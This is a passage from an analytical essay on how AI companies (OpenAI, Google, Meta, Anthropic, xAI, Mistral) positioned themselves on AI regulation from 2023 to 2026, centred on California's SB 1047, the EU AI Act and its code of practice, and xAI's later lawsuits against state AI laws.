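A rule that imposed compliance costs would have affected xAI very differently from a pause, because a newcomer has fewer people to do the testing and paperwork. The letter also called for measures of this kind, including new regulators, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm caused by AI. If Musk meant all of it, he was asking for costs that xAI would eventually have to pay. But these demands came later in the letter, and the pause got most of the attention.

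Musk's signature is a weak exception to the pattern, because the letter's ceiling suited xAI and signing required nothing of him. Under cross-examination in 2026, he had to explain why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed, and he played the letter down as "just an open, non-binding letter".

Musk may still have sincerely wanted a pause. Many people signed because they were worried, though a few of them also stood to gain. Gary Marcus signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, and neither was about to overtake OpenAI. The Decoder counted three researchers from Google's DeepMind among the signatories, even though the pause could have held back their employer. It also listed Emad Mostaque, who co-founded and ran Stability AI, a smaller AI company, and had a commercial reason much like Musk's.

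### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The best support for the pattern in 2023 came from Europe. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, and Aleph Alpha, an older German company, both trained general-purpose models but were far behind OpenAI in capability and money. Late in the negotiations over the AI Act, the two companies opposed its binding rules on foundation models, and their governments took their side. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first.

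They did not get what they wanted, because the deal that negotiators reached in December kept binding duties for all developers of general-purpose models, with partial exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks and report incidents.

It is hard to tell how much the two companies influenced their governments. Mistral's adviser Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was well connected. But the French and German governments badly wanted European competitors to the American firms, and might have resisted the rules anyway.

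Mistral's stance fits the leader-laggard pattern, but commercial interest explains it less neatly. The negotiators had been discussing a tiered scheme that would put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, which at the time meant GPT-4, not any of Mistral's. A laggard that cared only about profit should like a rule that mostly burdens the leader. But Mistral may have expected to build a model powerful enough to face those duties before long, in which case the threshold would have hindered it just as a licence would hinder a growing start-up.

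The laggards also shared their main argument, that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves, with other firms. Google and Microsoft had made nearly the same case in Brussels. Christina Montgomery of IBM had done so at Altman's Senate hearing, where she resisted the idea of a new agency.

### Where the firms stood at the end of 2023

OpenAI still led on capability in December 2023, with Anthropic and Google close behind. Google announced its Gemini models that month but held back the strongest version until the next year. The best models from Meta, xAI and Mistral were closer to the one that powered the original ChatGPT, and Aleph Alpha was further back.

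Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in July that he wanted a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models. Reporters found Meta lobbying against the AI Act's rules, but did not find Anthropic doing so.

| Firm | Capability | Stance in 2023 | Fit with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First | For licences on future models (testimony), against the EU's "high risk" label (lobbying) | Fits in Washington, exception in Brussels |
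| Google | Close behind | Against strict EU duties on general-purpose models (lobbying) | Exception if it counts as a leader |
| Anthropic | Close behind | For testing and audits (testimony) | Exception if it counts as a laggard |
| Meta | Behind | Against the EU's rules on general-purpose models (lobbying) | Fits |
| xAI | Behind | For a six-month ceiling (Musk's signature) | Exception, though the ceiling suited it |
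| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Behind | Against the EU's foundation-model rules (lobbying) | Fits |

Google would rank first by total revenue, so by that measure its lobbying in Brussels is a clear exception to the pattern. All the lobbying in the table opposed stricter rules, whether the firm was ahead or behind. The only support for rules was testimony and a signature.

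## 2024: OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic on California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, although it would have bound their rivals too. Anthropic got it weakened and then nearly endorsed it, while Elon Musk, whose xAI trailed them all, endorsed it outright.

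### What the bill required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

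The developer of a covered model had duties at three stages:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
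3. After release, it had to review its safeguards every year, have a senior executive sign a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Similarly serious harms also counted.

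The shutdown duty covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled. People who build on open models feared that developers would have to put a remote off switch into everything they published, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which rewrote this part in June, assured them that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch".

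The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For the cheapest covered model, that would be $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also award damages. Developers had to take reasonable care, the usual test in American negligence law, and a court could consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with comparable models.

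SB 1047 would have let employees report dangerous models, including those below its thresholds, to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and would have required developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supported the bill partly for this reason. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he said it would have prevented or exposed a safety violation he said he witnessed in 2022, when Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. That seems optimistic, because no model of that time was nearly large enough for the testing rules to apply.

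SB 1047 mainly imposed compliance costs, though it also included a disclosure rule. Its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models might also have held back whichever company reached a dangerous capability first, while its rivals caught up.

### Who would have paid

When the Assembly committee examined the bill in June, the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power that would bring them under it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. That was less than half the threshold, though Meta's next generation could easily have crossed it. The law would have applied to a handful of future models from companies that could spend over $100 million on one training run.

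SB 1047 exempted small competitors, which removes most of the profit in the usual story of regulatory capture. In Salop and Scheffman's version, a dominant company gains by burdening those competitors. Among covered companies, a fixed cost would weigh somewhat more on the poorer ones. For example, a $5 million compliance cost would add 5 percent to a $100 million training run and half a percent to a $1 billion one. Google would have had a slight edge over Anthropic, but a company that can raise $100 million for a single model won't give up over another $5 million.

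Critics still argued that the bill favored the giants. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that "it might protect the Big Tech". Opponents feared that Meta would stop publishing its models to avoid liability, leaving start-ups that could not train their own with nothing to build on. This explanation of how the bill could lead to regulatory capture is at least coherent, but if it were right, OpenAI and Google should have quietly supported the bill and Meta should have fought it, and only Meta behaved as predicted.

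### How Anthropic changed the bill

Anthropic did the most to change the bill's text. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent the Assembly's appropriations committee a "Support If Amended" letter, in which Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill in its current form. Dempsey argued that companies should have to write and publish a safety protocol, but that the state should not decide its contents. He also argued that a company should share liability for a catastrophe if a weak protocol contributed to it.

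Dempsey argued that a new state agency with no experience building advanced AI models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. He called his alternative "deterrence" and argued that even people who doubted the risk could accept it, since they would pay only if they turned out to be wrong.

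Wiener's amendments followed on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them, and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic got a good part of what it had asked for:

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the amendments |
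|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing or false protocols and imminent dangers | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
| Abolish the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Let the quality of a protocol count as evidence of reasonable care | Adopted |
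| Make fine-tuners responsible only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Adopted at $10 million, without the percentage |
| Remove the rule on uniform prices | Removed |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on cloud-computing customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Slightly narrower, with contractors still included |

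Anthropic had promised to support the bill if it got every change it asked for, and said it "may or may not" do so if it got only some. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had wanted. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It still worried that the state's rules for auditors would draw auditors' attention away from catastrophic risks, and that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred.

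Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version of SB 1047. When Anthropic endorsed a lighter California bill in 2025, it still complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

Having a safety framework was not enough to make a company want SB 1047, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had one and did not take the same side. Amodei's letter noted that the three had adopted frameworks, that some companies had not, and that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about theirs. A cynic could see self-interest in the letter, because a law requiring protocols would require little new work from Anthropic. Anthropic's suggestion that courts consider a protocol's quality would also favor a company that had put years of effort into one, though both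 advantages largely apply to OpenAI and Google too.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to

On the day that Amodei wrote to Newsom, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a letter headed "OPPOSE". OpenAI (2024) had two main objections. It argued that the federal government should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they are national security matters, and that if states competed with Washington for the few people who understand these risks, both would do the job worse. It also argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California while the United States was trying to stay ahead of China.

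Kwon praised the bill's aim and said that states had a role in matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. He hardly discussed what the bill would require of OpenAI. When he mentioned the safety protocols, for instance, his objection was that California would oversee them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*, Wiener replied that OpenAI had failed to address specific provisions, and that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, because it covered everyone who did business there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that OpenAI had taken four pages to make its only criticism.

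Google registered its position as "Oppose Unless Amended", meaning it would have dropped its opposition if lawmakers had made the changes it wanted. In a letter to lawmakers, it warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Because Google rents out computing power, it would also have had to check the identity and plans of its largest customers, a requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic did not face.

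Meta chose the milder label "Concerns", but its letter strongly criticized the bill. Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. No agreed benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing Wiener had in mind. Sherman also thought the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He objected, in a passage GovTech quoted, that developers could be held responsible for what other people did with their models.

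Meta had a point about fine-tuning. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and the bill required developers to assess that danger in advance. The Assembly committee itself doubted that this was possible. It used leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples are enough to begin changing a model's behavior. A hundred examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original training data. The August amendments spared people who did small amounts of fine-tuning, but did little to help the company that had published the model.

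### Why leaders opposed a rule that bound their rivals

By the usual measures, OpenAI and Google were leaders in August 2024. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot and models at or near the top of most tests, while Google was close behind on capability and far ahead on total revenue and computing power. The leader-laggard pattern predicts that both would support SB 1047. Both opposed it in formal filings, and OpenAI also had registered lobbyists working on the bill (Ghaffary, 2024). Both firms committed resources to these stances, and both are clear exceptions to the pattern.

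The simplest explanation for OpenAI's and Google's opposition is that SB 1047 would not have hurt the rivals they wanted to hurt. The chance that an audit would make Google, Meta or Anthropic quit was close to zero, so OpenAI could expect to pay for audits without gaining an advantage, and Google was in the same position. Their opposition therefore contradicts the leader-laggard pattern but not the idea that companies follow their commercial interests.

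However, compliance may have cost little. The Assembly committee said the requirements were "not onerous" and matched what developers already claimed to do, and Anthropic thought the burden was feasible for "companies like ours". Companies do lobby against small costs, since lobbying is cheap too, but the intensity of the fight suggests that more was at stake than the cost of compliance.

Liability is the most plausible explanation for the opposition to SB 1047. More users mean more chances for someone to misuse a model, and OpenAI said in August 2024 that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, far more than Claude. The fines also grew with the cost of training, so a company whose model cost $1 billion to train would risk $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Damages could be larger still, because the bill was meant to prevent disasters causing at least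 $500 million in damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this worried the companies. Having fewer users would also help explain why Anthropic was willing to propose shared liability.

But Kwon never mentioned liability in his letter. The closest evidence is a report in the Reuters explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* that OpenAI thought the bill created an uncertain legal environment. A company might well prefer to talk about national security than about its fear of lawsuits, but that is a guess about motives. For Meta, the liability argument is based on what the company wrote, although its exposure came from giving up control of its models, not from leading the market.

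OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because it wanted federal rules instead. This argument has some merit, since fifty state laws could be a nuisance, and Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system the year before. But none of the three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have required developers to test a model before releasing it. One backed the government's new AI Safety Institute, another gave researchers access to computing power, and the third funded AI education. Passing SB 1047 also would not have stopped Congress from replacing it, since the bill gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, and its audit rules had to be consistent with federal guidance.

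Anthropic agreed that national security risks might, in theory, be best handled federally, but it reached the opposite conclusion about the bill. Amodei thought Congress would not act in time, with serious misuse possible in one to three years. So a company's position depended on whether it preferred federal rules, whether it expected them to arrive, and whether it minded having none until then.

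### The trade groups

Much of the harshest opposition came from industry associations. In May, the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other groups signed a letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). One of the signatories was the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. The groups argued that the law should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology, and that the person who intends harm should be liable, not a developer who could not foresee it. They also thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, because a small model could be more harmful than a large one.

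The groups barely changed their position after the bill was amended in August. They told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto and complained of liability "regardless of culpability". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the amended text, under which a developer that had taken reasonable care would have met the standard. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched to promote open development, also asked for a veto.

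Through these groups, a company could register only "Concerns" while an organization it funded demanded that the governor veto the bill. Meta's label therefore probably understates its opposition. Still, not every sentence in an association's letter necessarily reflects the view of each member, because most members would never have trained a covered model and such letters tend to collect everybody's objections.

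### Was Anthropic a leader?

Whether Anthropic was an exception depends on how one measures rank. It was near the front on capability, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, matched or beat OpenAI's best public model on many standard tests. By that measure, Anthropic was a leader that leaned towards a binding rule, which fits the pattern. But it took in less than one billion dollars that year, while OpenAI took in several billion. Anthropic also rented its computing power from much larger companies. By those measures, it was an exception, because it was a laggard that leaned towards a rule that imposes compliance costs.

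Revenue is arguably the better measure for a rule that imposes compliance costs. Anthropic had the least revenue of the four companies and would have felt the cost most, yet it was the only one to say that the bill was probably worth having. That is some evidence of sincere concern about the risks, and it fits with the company's founders having left OpenAI partly over safety. But the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had backed the original bill. It had already gotten many of the parts it disliked removed, and it never formally supported the amended version.

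### The employees who disagreed

Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported that on 9 September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. They believed the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such risks and put reasonable safeguards in place.

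The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic; and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Former employees risk less by signing than current ones, and 120 people is a small number next to the companies' combined staff. Employees would also have benefited from the whistleblower rules. Still, many of the signatories probably owned shares in companies that the bill would have burdened, and they knew from the inside whether the tests were practical. Their judgment agrees with Anthropic's and makes it harder to believe that the requirements were unworkable.

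Two former OpenAI employees, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote an open letter that accused the company of scare tactics and contrasted its opposition to the bill with Altman's earlier calls for regulation. They praised Anthropic for raising specific concerns and proposing changes.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. A September YouGov poll found that nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. If public opinion mainly drove the companies' positions, as Amba Kak suggests, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have come to support it. At most, public opinion may explain why they kept praising the bill's goals while opposing it.

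Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Brice reported his objection that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them. He wanted a law about AI in high-risk settings, close to what Google and Microsoft had argued for in Brussels. He appointed experts led by Fei-Fei Li to advise on future rules, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were in California. Wiener answered that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

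## Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 and xAI's later record

On 26 August 2024, two days before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047, Elon Musk wrote on X that the state "should probably pass" the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic had stopped short of endorsing it. Musk's company, xAI, was younger and poorer than any of them, so under the leader-laggard pattern he should have opposed it too.

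### What Musk wrote

Musk called his endorsement of SB 1047 "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*. He wrote that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and compared it to regulating any other product that might endanger the public. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quoted a second post in which he said he was "just being consistent". He added that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too".

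The claim of 20 years is hard to confirm, as it would go back to 2004. Musk's best-known early warnings date from 2014, when he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence and suggested some regulatory oversight. In 2017 he urged American state governors to regulate AI before a disaster rather than after one. His documented advocacy therefore covers about ten years, but his first calls for oversight came before he had an AI company that a rule could help or hurt.

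Musk's endorsement probably annoyed people he had reason to please. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in xAI that spring, and *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) lists its co-founder Marc Andreessen among the bill's opponents. The endorsement also helped the bill's author, Scott Wiener, with whom Musk had clashed over a law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity.

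### Where xAI stood in August 2024

xAI had released a test version of its newest model, Grok-2, on 13 August. Grok-2 scored close to the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on standard tests. It also came near the top of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. It was not the best model available, so xAI was a laggard on capability, but only just.

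xAI was far behind OpenAI in revenue. Press reports later that year put xAI's sales at around $100 million a year, some of it from Musk's other companies, while OpenAI was taking in several billion. But xAI had raised $6 billion in May, so it had plenty of money to spend.

Computing power is harder to judge. xAI had much less than Google in total, but it had just opened a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, designed for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A week after posting about SB 1047, Musk announced that all 100,000 were online, which made the data center one of the largest training clusters in the world.

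The Memphis cluster would have brought xAI under the bill. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run typically gets perhaps a third of that. At that rate, the cluster's 100,000 chips would perform about 3.3 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 in about five weeks. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $168 million, well above the bill's other threshold of $100 million. Grok 3, which xAI trained in Memphis and released in February 2025, used several times 10^26 operations by outside estimates. Musk was therefore right that the bill would have affected xAI, even though the data center was in Tennessee.

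### Five explanations

Musk may have been sincere in supporting SB 1047. He had been warning about AI for a decade, and the bill would have applied to his next model. The main reason to doubt his sincerity is that in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause without disclosing that he had already founded an AI company.

Ari Paul, who founded the investment firm BlockTower Capital, thought Musk's endorsement was selfish. "You finished the data center and now want a regulatory moat," he wrote to Musk the next day. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus.AI, also criticized the endorsement, asking why Musk would want to hurt xAI's prospects. Both comments appeared in an article that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance republished.

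Paul was right about the timing, but SB 1047 regulated training runs, not data centers, so finishing the Memphis site early would not have exempted xAI from its requirements. The bill would also have done little to keep out competitors, because it exempted small developers. The only ones it might have kept out were start-ups rich enough to cross the threshold but too poor to pay for audits, and there can't have been many of those.

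Musk's quarrel with OpenAI is another possible motive, but his post saying that California should "probably" pass SB 1047 looks half-hearted as an attack on the company. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, fallen out with Sam Altman, and sued the company twice, the second time on 5 August 2024. OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August, and Musk came out for it five days later. The bill would have exposed OpenAI to more liability than xAI, because ChatGPT had far more users than Grok. But Musk usually put more effort into hurting OpenAI. In February 2025, for example, he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit that controlled it.

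xAI could easily afford to comply, which may also have mattered. If audits and paperwork had cost $5 million a year, that would have been less than 0.1% of the $6 billion xAI had just raised. Even a first fine on a $168 million training run would have been about $17 million. But OpenAI and Google could afford compliance at least as easily, and both opposed the bill. Low costs can explain why Musk did not object, but he would have needed another reason to support the bill publicly.

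The remaining possibility is that Musk's endorsement had little commitment behind it. xAI's four main rivals had all sent lawmakers formal letters about the bill, while *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* lists only Musk's personal endorsement for xAI.

These explanations are hard to separate by looking at August 2024 alone, since all five are consistent with a single post. They differ in what they predict about Musk's and xAI's later behavior:

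| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sincere fear of catastrophe | Support for later laws on catastrophic risk, at some cost to xAI |
| A moat against newcomers | Lobbying for rules that smaller developers would struggle to meet |
| Injury to OpenAI | Support for the rules that OpenAI opposes |
| A cost that xAI could bear | Little resistance to cheap rules, more to expensive ones |
| Cheap talk | Occasional remarks in favor of safety rules, but no filings or money |

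### The European code

The first good test came in July 2025, when the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few that build the most advanced ones.

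xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement that The Star (2025) reported, it said that it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI appears separately, with a note that it must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

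A company that wanted only to avoid paperwork would probably have signed the transparency chapter and rejected the safety chapter, which requires much more than a form documenting the model. xAI's choice is therefore some evidence that Musk treats catastrophic risk differently from other subjects of regulation.

xAI's decision to sign the safety chapter is not very strong evidence, though. The Act's safety duties bind xAI whether it signs or not, and the Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signing therefore added little to what the law already required of xAI. Refusing to sign the other two chapters created more of a burden, because xAI now has to prove its compliance in some other way.

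### The lawsuits

xAI has since gone to court against three state laws, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

The month he vetoed SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. They must describe in general terms where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face and explained xAI's two main claims, that the law forces the company to reveal trade secrets and that it forces the company to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case went on, and xAI appealed. Bernal complained that xAI had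 relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

In April 2026 xAI sued over a Colorado law that requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, for example in mortgage lending or hiring. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, objecting that the law punished unintentional discrimination while exempting algorithms designed to promote diversity. According to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), a federal court paused enforcement, and a compromise bill dropped the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moved the law's start to January 2027.

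In July 2026 xAI sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that on 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. xAI appealed the same day.

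On subject matter alone, these cases are compatible with Musk's endorsement of SB 1047. A person can fear that AI will cause mass casualties and still think that a state should not ask what data a company used. The Colorado and Minnesota laws deal with discrimination and sexual images, which are serious but not the kind of danger Musk has warned about for a decade.

The trouble is the legal arguments, which reach much further than the laws. In the California case, the outcome may depend on how strictly the courts examine a law that makes a company publish something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

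- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which covers commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must not go further than necessary.
- The most lenient standard lets the state require factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to its purpose.

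xAI wants strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal applied the intermediate standard and warned that xAI might yet win on free speech as the case developed. California wants a more lenient standard. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July 2026 that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the laws that require safety disclosures in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for a group that filed a brief against xAI, expected the courts to lean towards California, but told Transformer that one could plausibly say xAI "doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period".

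Safety laws might be easier to strike down than AB 2013. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. They point to a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, which a federal appeals court blocked partly because it made businesses "opine" on those risks. The size of a training dataset is a fact, but whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a company's precautions are good enough, is closer to a judgment. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a safety protocol full of such judgments, so xAI's lawyers are now making an argument that could have led a court to strike down part of the bill Musk endorsed.

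The Colorado complaint raises a similar problem. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act", so a state interferes with protected speech when it makes a company change its training data or instructions. A state that forbids the release of a model until its developer makes it safer is also demanding changes. A court might well allow that, because preventing mass casualties is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, but the company would have a constitutional objection that it did not have before.

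None of this proves that xAI is trying to bring down the safety laws. Lawyers tend to make every argument that might win, and xAI also has narrower arguments, about trade secrets and vague wording, that would damage the laws less. But a company that badly wanted binding rules on catastrophic risk would have had a good reason to use only the narrower arguments.

### Silence on the later safety laws

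Between 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that made the largest developers publish safety information. California's SB 53 was a much lighter successor to SB 1047, so anyone who supported the earlier bill out of conviction should have found SB 53 easy to support. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) found no public stance from xAI on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or preemption. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found none on Illinois's SB 315 either.

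xAI can't have overlooked SB 53, because the law applied to it. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted only three models that met the thresholds, from developers that included OpenAI and xAI. The company has since published a safety framework to comply with the law, according to Longterm Wiki's *xAI*.

xAI took no public position on SB 53 or SB 315, which also counts against two of the explanations for Musk's support of SB 1047. If he had backed SB 1047 to hurt OpenAI, xAI should have backed SB 53, since OpenAI was urging Newsom not to add state requirements. It should also have commented on SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed. Nor does xAI's silence fit the theory that he wanted a regulatory moat, because a company that valued one would have lobbied for rules of this kind when they were close to becoming law.

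The Future of Life Institute's record is incomplete. It also lists "no public stance" for xAI on the EU's AI Act, although the company had publicly called parts of the Act detrimental to innovation. xAI may have spoken to lawmakers in private, but private support would be unusual for Musk, who owns X and posts there constantly.

The Institute's 2026 index also assessed xAI's voluntary safety measures. The reviewers gave xAI an F, and it fell from fourth place to seventh of nine companies. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked a dangerous test result to a decision about whether to release the model. The Institute has long campaigned for stricter rules and might be expected to grade hard, but it had little reason to be hostile to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. The grade shows that Musk has not been willing to do much about safety before a law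 requires it, but he may still be sincere about regulation, since someone can want a law precisely because competition makes it hard to be careful alone.

Musk's political spending supports the same conclusion. The index lists large political donations connected with Anthropic and OpenAI, and none for xAI. Musk himself spent more than $250 million in 2024, mostly to elect Donald Trump, whose party's platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. That order was the closest thing to a federal rule on frontier models, and Hetzner had pointed out the day after Musk's post that the next president could easily undo it. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Musk had many reasons to support Trump, and AI was probably not near the top of the list, which itself weakens the idea that fear of AI drives his politics.

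### How firm the exception is

Musk's endorsement meets the formal test because the owner of a lagging company publicly supported a binding rule that would impose compliance costs on his company. xAI was behind by every measure, although only narrowly on capability, and Musk knew that the bill would affect it.

A mixture of sincere fear and talk that required little of him best explains Musk's later record. He probably does believe that AI could be catastrophic, since he said so long before it could have helped xAI, and in September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "Dario is right". xAI's signature on the European safety chapter is consistent with that belief. But Musk has given up little for it, and xAI's only lawsuits over AI rules have been against them, which is stronger evidence than a post on X. SB 1047 would have placed little burden on xAI, which probably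 made it easier for him to act on his belief.

Whether Musk's post counts as xAI's stance is open to question, but he controls the company, so his opinion comes as close to company policy as any individual's could. At Google, by contrast, one executive's remark might contradict what the lobbyists are doing, and outsiders would have to guess which represented the company. Musk's control also makes it harder to excuse the lack of a letter of support from xAI to Wiener, since he did not need to persuade a board or a policy department to send one, and the governor took another month to decide on the bill.

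## 2025: transparency laws, the European code and political spending

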